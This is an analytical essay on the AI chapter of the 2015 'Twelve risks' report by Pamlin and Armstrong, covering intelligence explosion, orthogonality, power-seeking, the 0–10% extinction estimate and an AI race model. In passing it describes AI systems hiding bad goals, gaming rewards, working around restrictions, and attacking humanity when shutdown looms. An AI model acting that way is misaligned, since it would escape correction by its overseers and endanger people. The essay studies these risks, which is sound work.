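# How the Pamlin–Armstrong "12 Risks" report framed artificial intelligence as a catastrophic risk

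## Why the report expected smarter-than-human AI to be hard to control

In February 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm published *Global Challenges – Twelve risks that threaten human civilisation*, by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, which lists artificial intelligence (AI) beside dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. Its chapter on AI argues in two paragraphs that people could not easily control a very intelligent AI. The paragraphs have many footnotes but little explanation. Pamlin and Armstrong use "AI" to mean a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level.

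1. Such a machine would gain at once from faster computers and from any progress in computing, and its owners could train it for a profession and copy it at will. The endnotes give no source for this.
2. If it became skilled at computer research it could improve itself, and its intelligence might then rise very quickly. The sources are the philosopher David Chalmers's "The singularity" (2010), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's "Intelligence explosion: Evidence and import" (2012) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013).
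3. Neither its makers nor an international regulator could easily control it. The source is a 2012 paper by Grant Wilson on international law and emerging technologies.
4. Given almost any initial goals, it would probably try to raise its own intelligence and to acquire as many resources as possible. The source is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007).
5. If its goals do not spell out the survival and value of humanity in exhaustive detail, it will build a world without humans, or without anything that gives human life meaning. The source is Muehlhauser and Louie Helm's "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" (2012).

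Although Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's centre at Oxford, none of the six works cited under the five premises has an FHI author. Three come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation around Yudkowsky. The chapter cites FHI's work on more peripheral topics: a paper on how badly people predict AI, a roadmap for copying brains into software, and a model of arms races. Pamlin and Armstrong cite Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) for the claim that intelligence and values are independent when summarising a survey of proposed responses to AI risk, which Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy wrote for MIRI. The chapter's notes do not cite Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

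The split is not very significant, because the field was tiny. Pamlin and Armstrong count only three small organisations that worked mainly on the risks of AI, and people moved freely between them. For example, Salamon and Bostrom's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011) sketched a paper with nearly the same title as the one Muehlhauser and Salamon published a year later. The footnotes are therefore not very independent of one another, since several cite people from the same small group who agreed with each other.

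### Copies, hardware and the intelligence explosion

The first premise looks the safest, and much of it is already true, since companies run many copies of a single model at once. Its most doubtful part is "at will", because every copy needs chips and electricity, and faster hardware improves performance less than one might expect. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points to chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, where exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. A machine would still gain from better computers, but this limits how much.

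The second premise goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1966 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design an even better machine. The outcome then depends on how much each generation improves on the last. Chalmers assumes a "proportionality thesis", on which any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% better than the one before, the gain after 73 generations is more than a thousandfold, since 1.1⁷³ is about 1,050. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, considers the same loop with shrinking gains. If each gain is half the last, intelligence grows as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … and never exceeds twice its starting value. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers with Chalmers's proof by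 induction but notes that it assumes proportionality. The proof therefore cannot settle the dispute, which is about that assumption. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), which came out in the same month as the report, Yampolskiy had called even the possibility of such software "unproven".

Thorstad makes the fullest case for expecting returns to fall. One reason is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014 only because research spending rose fast enough to offset an eighteenfold drop in research productivity. A single bottleneck can also limit progress. If nine tenths of an algorithm's running time is sped up, the remaining tenth still limits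 the overall speedup to tenfold. Chalmers's evidence for proportionality, by contrast, is one comparison between Alan Turing and an average person, taken from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

This seems right as a criticism of the argument for proportionality, but it may not defeat the second premise, because falling returns can slow a feedback loop without stopping it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites an economic model by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in which growth accelerates without limit despite diminishing returns to the inputs that can be accumulated, provided that returns to producing ideas diminish slowly enough. The essay disputes this result because it relies on spillovers of knowledge to cancel the diminishing returns, but neither side has measured the quantity that matters.

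Thorstad also disputes a stronger claim than Pamlin and Armstrong need, that growth will continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. But a machine might be hard to control if it were only somewhat better than its overseers at the tasks on which oversight depends and ran in thousands of copies, so the control problem could remain even if the extreme version of the explosion is false.

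More recent developments bear mostly on this second premise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which William MacAskill co-wrote, forecasts that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. So the machines skilled at computer research that Pamlin and Armstrong treated as hypothetical now exist. Nobody yet knows how the returns will hold up over many further rounds.

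### The missing case for uncontrollability

The third claim matters most but has the weakest cited support. Judging by its title, Wilson's paper is about minimising catastrophic risks through international law. Pamlin and Armstrong cite it again in their chapter on unknown risks, beside a statement that suitable regulatory regimes would help. It is an odd source for the claim that regulators could not easily cope, and a paper on law seems to have little to do with whether engineers could.

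The rest of the chapter offers better support. According to one endnote, most risks belong to decision theory, where one picks the best option against an indifferent environment, while AI belongs to game theory, because an intelligent agent, unlike an asteroid, can react to what people decide. Effective regulation would also be very difficult without knowing what forms AIs will take, according to a note to the chapter's diagram. In the chapter's summary of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, many of the proposed safeguards have serious problems or limited effect, though the two reviewers still thought some were worth pursuing, such as confining the AI to answering questions (an "Oracle AI").

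The report's point about unknown forms is now dated, because regulators can examine the systems in question. But this has helped less than hoped, because the systems turned out to be very hard to understand. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is sceptical of the larger argument but still grants that current systems remain difficult to interpret and that an agent with bad goals may have an incentive to hide them.

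### Intelligence without good intentions

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, there is no guarantee that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is good and then do it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly around his strange preference, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

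Bostrom allows for exceptions. A very simple system might not have room for complex goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the orthogonality thesis only covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It removes a reason to assume that an intelligent machine would have good goals, but it doesn't show which goals engineers are likely to produce. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers it a fair worry that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want something picked at random from all possible desires.

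Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument for AI risk uses two senses of intelligence at once. They say the machine that outwits humanity has general intelligence, which should include the ability to reflect on its goals, while the machine in the orthogonality thesis is only good at pursuing them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies with the example of a machine that is devoted to making paperclips and does reflect on its goal. The machine needs a criterion to decide whether another goal would be better, and its only criterion is paperclips, so it would judge a change of goal to be terrible.

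This reply is sound but incomplete, because a machine's surroundings can give it reasons to change its goals. Bostrom mentions an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its word so that others will deal with it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) offers similar counterexamples, but they depend on the environment and so count only against a strong form of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, makes the stronger claim that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

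### Almost any goal

Under orthogonality, an AI could have almost any goal, but the fourth premise is meant to make its behaviour predictable anyway. Omohundro argues that a system with a goal will model and improve itself because doing so helps it achieve that goal. Improving itself pushes it to clarify the goal as a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. Tampering with that function would threaten the goal, so the system protects the function and then itself. Finally, it gathers resources and uses them efficiently, since these help with nearly everything. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and defines them as present "unless explicitly counteracted". Pamlin and Armstrong include the drives but omit this exception. They also write of "maximal" resources, which goes well beyond Omohundro's abstract.

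Gallow tests the idea by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Between any two acts, such desires are as likely to favour one as the other. With more acts to choose from, some biases appear. One favours acts that leave less to chance. If P(W) is the probability that an act leads to world W, the spread of the act's expected utility across random desires is proportional to √ΣP(W)². The square root is 1 when the result is certain and about 0.71 for a coin-flip between two worlds. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be either the best or the worst option. Sia also tends to keep its desires and to prefer choices that leave it more choices later.

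None of these is a bias towards resources, self-improvement, or even survival. A randomly motivated Sia will often choose Russian roulette over a safe option if the roulette leads to further choices and the safe option doesn't. Gallow finds "grains of truth" in the convergence thesis but judges it mostly false.

The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which defines power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. It proves several precise versions of the claim that agents with random goals tend to prefer more power. The results have gaps, because some positions cannot be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get the other nine with equal chances. In the other, it can give any one outcome three times the weight of each of the others. An agent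 that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first position (expected utility 1 against 0.92), while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second (0.25 against 0.11). Which position is more powerful therefore depends on what the agent wants, which nobody knew.

The gaps matter much less when an agent can get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as anything else for every agent that maximises expected utility, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney thinks we may learn rather little from convergence in a world of many powers, where nobody can hope to come close to that. So the fourth premise depends on the second. The prediction that a machine will seek power is fairly strong if self-improvement puts it far ahead of everyone else, but weak otherwise. Tarsney also assumes that agents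 have random goals and maximise expected utility, and does not argue that real AIs will have random goals.

### Goals in exhaustive detail

An AI that seeks power would have to seek a great deal of it before humanity disappeared. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with most goals, that agents will tend to pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point where success means permanently disempowering humanity. Money, for example, would help most people get most of what they want, but few of them would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other things. Pamlin and Armstrong's argument needs the third claim, but their sources mostly support the first.

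They fill this gap with the fifth premise, that the machine will not care about anything its goals leave out. This fits an AI whose programmers write down its goals. One of the chapter's endnotes describes "directly coding safe behaviour" as extremely difficult. Thorstad replies that programmers no longer have to specify goals this way. Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused and gave appropriate moral reasons. A machine that has learned from human writing understands that a request to cure cancer comes with unstated limits.

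The objection is fair as a criticism of the words "exhaustive detail", but much weaker as an argument about control. A refusal in conversation is evidence that a model can state the reasons against a plan, but the model might still act differently when using tools over a long task. Under the orthogonality thesis, we can't infer a system's motives from what it understands. Training has added another difficulty, because developers reward behaviour and cannot directly check what goal they have instilled. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

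Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems and that no known case comes near the failure the argument requires. There is still no such case, but the examples are no longer limited to simple systems. In 2026, developers and testers have reported far more capable agents that worked around restrictions to finish a task. These reports are relevant to the fifth premise because they show that an AI can understand ordinary human limits and still act outside them, and to the third because the agents' developers had tried to prevent this. They do not come close to showing that a small error in an AI's goals would lead to human extinction. Pamlin and Armstrong partly concede this in the notes to their diagram, where they write that "partial friendliness" may be enough to control AIs in some circumstances.

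### Extinction or nothing

Pamlin and Armstrong follow the five premises with their most distinctive claim, that extremely intelligent AI is more likely to end humanity than to cause a moderate disaster. For most of the twelve risks, the reverse is true. They reason that an AI would turn on people only if it thought it would probably win, and would otherwise stay integrated into society. If it did attack, and could bring down civilisation, it could also kill the survivors. This would explain why they give the same figures for an infinite impact (extinction, or a collapse without recovery) as for the lesser damage that might lead to one.

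The first half of this argument is too quick. Suppose winning is worth 1 to the AI, losing 0 and peaceful coexistence *s*, and its chance of winning is *p*. An AI that maximises expected utility attacks when *p* is greater than *s*. If peace gives it 80% of what it wants, it attacks only if its chance of winning is above 80%. If it expects people to shut it down tomorrow, *s* is close to zero and a 5% chance of winning is enough. Tarsney makes the general point that agents who would otherwise have very little power may accept large sacrifices or risks to get absolute power. Most of these desperate attacks would fail but still do harm, though less than a successful one. An AI may also overestimate its chance of winning. Pamlin and Armstrong allow for something similar in another note, where people contain an attack because the AIs had to strike before they were ready.

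Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise a doubt about the second half. States seek power but do not necessarily obliterate every rival, since they may place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI could likewise want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. An AI able to kill the survivors would not necessarily have a reason to do so, and the argument that it would have one depends on the fourth and fifth premises, which have their own problems.

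### Many AIs, or human ones

Pamlin and Armstrong did not think the intelligence explosion was certain. In an endnote, they describe two ways the returns to intelligence might diminish. An AI might make a few easy improvements to itself and then find the remaining problems too hard for its slightly better mind, so that its progress levels off, as in Walsh's series. Or greater intelligence might not bring greater power. For example, they say that no entity, however persuasive, could get 99% of Britain to vote for its party. The speed of experiments might also limit scientific progress, as might the fact that humans have already solved the easy problems.

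The second kind deserves more attention than it gets in the later debate, since it would limit even an AI that had gone through a full intelligence explosion. The British election example offers only slight comfort, though, because nobody needs 99% of the vote to take power.

With low returns of either kind, Pamlin and Armstrong expect an "ecology" of many AIs at different levels doing different work. The dangers then are economic collapse as software replaces workers, war with AI weapons, and whatever other technologies the AIs make possible. Their sources had long disagreed about whether there would be one dominant AI or many. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) debate the question at book length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, doubts that a single project would leave everyone behind. In 2026 several companies have models of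 similar strength, so the world looks more like the scenario with many AIs, but this came about through competition, without the low returns that were supposed to cause it. It may not be stable. Pamlin and Armstrong note that separate AIs might merge by sharing code or negotiating a common goal, and thousands of copies of one model already share their code.

Pamlin and Armstrong also saw some hope in whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain's neurons and connections in enough detail to simulate their physics and chemistry in software. If it worked, the copy should behave as the original would. They expected such minds to have safer goals and to be less likely to become extremely intelligent, though more likely to be able to suffer. Bostrom agrees that an emulation might inherit human motives, but warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. An emulation would also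 be as easy to copy and speed up as any other program, so the first premise would apply to it too. Thorstad expects quick early improvements, such as from simplifying the simulated neurons, and then diminishing returns, a point Bostrom concedes. Developers instead trained their models on human writing. Those models have picked up a good deal of human moral understanding from it, but they aren't copies of anyone whose character we know.

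## The estimate of 0–10% within a century

In the probability chapter of *Twelve risks that threaten human civilisation*, Pamlin gives AI a 0–10% chance of reaching the infinite threshold (damage that could set off a slide into permanent collapse) within 100 years, and the same chance of an infinite impact. The separately published executive summary, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), credits Armstrong with the chapter on the twelve risks, which argues that AI would be hard to control, and Pamlin with everything else.

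He gives equal figures because most experts assume that an AI able to cross the threshold could probably also cause the worst outcome, and that it would escape control very quickly. He calls the possibility almost "all or nothing".

Pamlin acknowledges that the estimate has little support. He writes that AI is the risk "where least is known", and that even people who think it possible do not claim to know what a working AI would look like. The only existing estimates came from a small group of people, many of whom had "a passion for AI". He describes the asteroid figures as rigorous calculations and the AI figures as "guesstimates by interested experts", and warns that some of his numbers may change by orders of magnitude. The executive summary calls all the numbers "placeholder estimates". He publishes them anyway because, without a number, planners tend to act as if the probability were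 zero.

### A conference poll and a blog post

Pamlin cites two sources for the AI figure. One is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), which reports an informal questionnaire from a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For superintelligent AI, the median answers were 10% for at least a million deaths, 5% for at least a billion and 5% for human extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people answered. They left out blank responses, but some may have meant zero, and counting those would have lowered the medians. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably also think them more likely than most people do. Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results sceptically, and Pamlin advises even more scepticism.

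His other source is a 2013 post on Alexander Kruel's website, "Probability of unfriendly and friendly AI", which he cites together with its readers' comments. Pamlin's endnote does not list Kruel's earlier, more systematic interviews with 37 experts, which AI Impacts describes in *Kruel AI Interviews*. In 2011 and 2012, Kruel asked them how likely human extinction would be if somebody built a self-modifying general AI without proving it safe. Most seem to have found extinction implausible. Brandon Rohrer put it below 1%, Peter Gacs near 1% and Pat Hayes at zero. Michael Dyer, however, was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if the machines chose to keep some. Because the question assumed that such an AI had already been built, the experts who answered near zero would give an even lower overall probability of extinction.

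Pamlin does not explain how he got from his sources to 0–10%. The survey's 5% for extinction is the midpoint of his range, and its 10% for a million deaths is the top, so he might have based the range on either figure. A million deaths would be a poor match, though, since he elsewhere associates the infinite threshold with about two billion victims.

Early in the report, Pamlin contrasts his work with religious prophecies of doom, saying it relies on "scientific evidence from peer-reviewed sources". That is not true of the AI estimate, which relies on an institute's own write-up of an informal poll and on a blog post. The endnote also cites the poll as "civil wars 98.3", which looks like an apparently unchecked fragment of the poll's table, where the row for all wars "(including civil wars)" begins with 98% and 30%.

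Better evidence was readily available. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports their 2012–2013 survey of four groups of experts on when high-level machine intelligence might arrive and what risks it would bring. A short version of the paper came out in 2014. Müller also attended the January 2014 workshop for Pamlin's project at FHI, where the agenda included the question of who could provide estimates of the risks.

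In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 estimates of this kind and found that researchers often keep quoting badly made ones when sounder ones exist. They recommend structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer, see one another's reasoning and then answer again. A single round of guesses at a conference is much less rigorous. Calculated estimates can also be unreliable. In one example, two analyses of the danger from laboratory research on influenza used the same simple model, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Pamlin is right that the asteroid figures are far better than the AI figures, but several of his other figures may be no better than those for AI.

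### AI beside the other eleven risks

The last column below divides the chance of an infinite impact by the chance of reaching the threshold. The result is the share of threshold-level disasters that would go on to have an infinite impact if Pamlin's numbers were right.

| Risk | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Share that become final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | 100% |
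| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1.3% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1.5% |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | no estimate | – |
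| Global system collapse | no estimate | no estimate | – |
| Future bad global governance | no estimate | no estimate | – |

For infinite impact, AI's upper bound of 10% is 100 times the estimate for unknown consequences and 2,000 times the estimate for nuclear war. The other eight estimates of infinite impact add up to about 0.14%, so the total risk of extinction or permanent collapse implied by the report depends almost entirely on where AI falls in its range. For the threshold, AI's upper bound is only twice the 5% given to four other risks.

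The difference comes from the last column, which gives the share of disasters that become final. If AI's share were 2%, the highest for any other risk, its upper estimate for infinite impact would be 0.2%, only twice the figure for unknown consequences.

Pamlin also seems to have used the 2008 poll unevenly. Its median for extinction through nanotech weapons was 5%, the same as for AI, and its median for an engineered pandemic was 2%. He cites the poll for nanotechnology and synthetic biology too, but gives each 0.01%, which is 500 and 200 times lower than the poll's medians. He also lists other works for both risks, which may explain the lower figures, but he doesn't say how he combined them. If he had used the poll's medians throughout, AI and nanotechnology would have tied for the highest estimate. For unknown consequences he cites only the poll, which contains no estimate for unknown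 risks.

One chart in the executive summary gives both of its estimates for AI as 0.01%, but another chart on the same page gives 0–10%. The first chart's other 22 entries, two for each remaining risk, match the body of the report, so the 0.01% figures are probably a misprint. As printed, they put AI level with nanotechnology for infinite impact.

### Would every AI catastrophe be final?

Pamlin infers what an AI would do from what it could do. Even if any AI able to cross the threshold could also cause extinction, it might not do so, or people might stop it. In his own chapter, Armstrong allows for economic collapse, war with AI weapons, and an AI attack that people contain. Any of these might do enough damage to cross the threshold but still leave people able to recover.

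An infinite impact crosses the threshold by definition. The chance of crossing the threshold is therefore the chance of an infinite impact plus the chance of a lesser disaster that still crosses it. The two levels can be equally likely only if such lesser disasters have no chance of happening. If the chance of an infinite impact is 4% and the chance of a lesser disaster is 3%, for example, the chance of crossing the threshold is 7%. Both 4% and 7% fall within 0–10%, so the printed ranges are compatible with Armstrong's chapter, but Pamlin's statement that "there is no difference between the two impact levels" is not. His statement also conflicts with his earlier remark that none of the twelve risks is likely to lead directly to an infinite impact.

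The 2008 poll partly supports his view. AI was the only risk with the same median probability for a billion deaths as for extinction. For nuclear war the median fell from 10% to 1%, and for natural pandemics from 5% to 0.05%. This suggests that participants thought an AI that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone, although equal medians do not prove that any one person thought so. The median for an AI disaster with at least a million deaths was twice the median for extinction from AI.

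The results of a large forecasting tournament, published in 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, suggest otherwise. Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the chance that it would cause extinction by then. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, gave medians of about 2.1% and 0.38%. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% and 3%. Extinction therefore made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the catastrophe risk in both groups, which is much more than the 2% or less that Pamlin's figures imply for other risks, but far from 100%. Applying that share to his 10% ceiling for the threshold would give a ceiling of around 2% for infinite impact. The comparison is rough, because a tenth of humanity is fewer than two billion people and an infinite impact includes permanent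 collapse as well as extinction. Adjusting for either difference would raise the share.

### One in ten per century, one in two hundred per year

Pamlin suggests comparing his risks with a rule for insurers, who must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is the same every year, *a*, then the chance of getting through a century is (1 − *a*)¹⁰⁰. At the estimate's upper limit of 10%, this equals 0.9, so *a* ≈ 0.105%, or about one in 950. The insurers' threshold is 0.5% a year, which compounds to about 39% over a century. Even the upper limit for AI would therefore be about a fifth of the insurers' annual threshold.

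Pamlin notes that a one-year rule "would exclude many of the risks in this report", but by his own figures it would exclude all of them. Even with AI counted at its maximum of 10%, the ten threshold figures add up to only about 32%.

This reflects the rule more than it reflects AI. Regulators can tolerate a few insurers failing because customers can move to another one, but nobody could tolerate the loss of civilisation in the same way. The constant rate is also unrealistic for AI, because the risk would be close to zero until somebody built a sufficiently capable machine and might then be high for a few years. Still, the British government had used a figure of this size before. Its 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction when it calculated how much to discount the future, which comes to 9.5% per century.

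A harder problem for a decision-maker is that the range starts at zero. It isn't a confidence interval, and Pamlin doesn't say which parts of it he thinks more likely. With the 7.2 billion people alive in 2013, a 10% chance of extinction means 720 million expected deaths, a 1% chance means 72 million and a zero chance means none. Nuclear war, at 0.005%, means 360,000. The range therefore allows AI to be by far the worst of the twelve risks or no risk at all. It does tell a government that Pamlin would not go above one in ten, but that is little help in dividing a budget between AI and pandemics.

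The problem gets worse under the ethical rule Pamlin proposes for infinite impacts, that no gain can outweigh even a small probability of one. Taken literally, this rule makes 0.1% as compelling as 10%, so all that matters is whether the probability is zero. Pamlin wanted numbers so that planners would stop assuming zero, but the range includes zero, so they can still assume it. A median with some indication of the spread would have been more useful, and would have followed the report's own advice to consider the whole probability distribution.

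### In the press

The *Financial Times* weekend article *Twelve ways the world could end* (2015) presented the report as the first serious scientific assessment of the gravest risks, by a team from Oxford University and the foundation. Pamlin was much less confident, calling his chapter "an initial overview".

A reader's summary on the technology news site Slashdot, *Oxford University Researchers List 12 Global Risks To Human Civilization*, described nuclear war and extreme climate change as "topping the list". The report presents these two risks first, but its figures do not rank them first. Both have the same 5% threshold figure as pandemics and unknown consequences, and AI has the highest upper bound on both measures.

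### Later estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, an FHI philosopher who had attended the 2014 workshop, gave about one in ten as his best guess for the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century. This matches the top of Pamlin and Armstrong's range. A comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum page for *Existential risk from AI survey results* places that survey's answers notably above Ord's figure, the 2008 poll's, and Pamlin and Armstrong's. It includes the caveat that most such numbers are not directly comparable and should be taken with "oodles of salt".

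The largest body of expert opinion comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes a 2023 mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, a time frame closer to Pamlin's.

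The median matches the one from Oxford fifteen years earlier and falls in the middle of Pamlin's range. The mean is above the top of that range because a minority gave very high answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents in the same survey gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. So 10% may have been a reasonable upper limit for a typical expert's estimate, but it was too low to cover the full range of expert opinion. The mean is the relevant number for a planner who gives every expert equal weight, since expected losses depend on it.

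Prominent individuals have given even higher estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, 20% for Yoshua Bengio, 46% for Paul Christiano and more than 95% for Yudkowsky. It also notes that some experts give practically zero, that many give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean anything from extinction to a permanent loss of control. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave 10–25%, for example, but he was talking about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which sounds more like Pamlin's threshold than an infinite impact. All these figures are informed judgements, as the Oxford ones were, because there is no record of extinctions to calculate from.

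The highest group average, a mean of 50.5%, comes from the least representative sample, an audience polled before a public event on AI risk at Harvard. The median answer fell between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this audience and AI researchers partly to differences in wording, partly to two further years of progress in AI, and partly to the audience having chosen to come. The people who filled in Sandberg and Bostrom's questionnaire were also self-selected.

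## What the report proposed to do about AI

The AI chapter of *Global Challenges* has a diagram of how an AI disaster might unfold, with 21 short notes, but no list of recommendations. The first seven notes cover areas where people could intervene. Armstrong does not rank these areas or say who should act on them. One of them, research by teams that do not care about security, is included only because it makes things worse. None of the 21 notes proposes stopping or slowing AI research.

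### The seven areas

Armstrong is lukewarm about most of the proposals. He has doubts about regulating AI before its form is known, and he expects general mitigation to be of little use against an intelligent opponent, though it might help people after a conflict. He says military research will produce AIs built for military purposes, "but possibly with more safeguards than other designs", though he gives no evidence for the extra safeguards.

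His view of global coordination depends on how AI develops. If many AIs of limited power share the world, cooperation has clear benefits. If the first group to build an AI gains a large advantage, that group's decisions matter more than the general international climate. This seems right about diplomacy in general, but a large advantage for the first group also makes developers race, which strengthens the case for coordination among them.

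The other two areas, both technical, are "Friendly AI" projects and designs that restrict an AI's abilities or goals. Armstrong writes that a safe outcome depends on how much effort goes into safety as opposed to simply building an AI. In an endnote he calls the balance "very uneven". The three small organisations he counts on the safety side are FHI, MIRI and the Cambridge centre for existential risk. This count was generous, since another endnote describes the Cambridge centre as studying extinction-level risks from technology in general.

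The chapter also gives reasons to start early. In 2013 Anders Sandberg of FHI told an AI conference in Beijing that current research did not seem to lead directly to dangerous AI, but that it was time to design safety measures. The work might require solving hard philosophical problems, and AI might improve suddenly.

### Friendly, restricted or unambitious

According to one of Armstrong's endnotes, a dangerous AI is intelligent enough to acquire great power and has goals incompatible with full human survival and flourishing. Designers can try to remove either property.

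Friendly AI projects try to make a machine's goals compatible with human survival. Oracle AI limits the machine's ability to influence the world without changing its goals. Reduced-impact AI also works on the goals, but it only requires the machine to aim to change the world very little, not to care about people.

An AI running a factory might be able to make more goods by poisoning a nearby town. A friendly AI would refuse because it cares about the townspeople, while a reduced-impact AI would refuse because killing them is a large change. The designers of a reduced-impact AI would not have to spell out everything that people value, but they would have to define what counts as a small change. Much of what people want from a powerful AI is also a large change. Armstrong, for example, hopes that a powerful AI could combat most of the report's other risks.

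He does not choose between these approaches. He comes closest to ranking them when he summarizes a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, who considered value learning the most promising long-term approach. A value-learning machine learns what people want, so nobody has to write its goals by hand. Their second choice was a machine with a human-like architecture, which might be easier to build but less reliable.

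### The race model

The chapter's most developed policy idea appears in its list of events from 2013. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

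A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8, so it gains 0.008. It also accepts an extra 0.01 of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team then has a 25% chance of success, compared with 50% if both had kept to complete safety.

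With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time. The risk a team adds by reducing safety matters only if that team wins, so it now deters the team less, while the gain from reducing safety is the same. Safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Lower enmity reduces the risk, because a team that minds losing less has less to gain from overtaking. In this scenario the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*) for *n* teams, or zero if µ is at least *en*.

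Information is the surprising part. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

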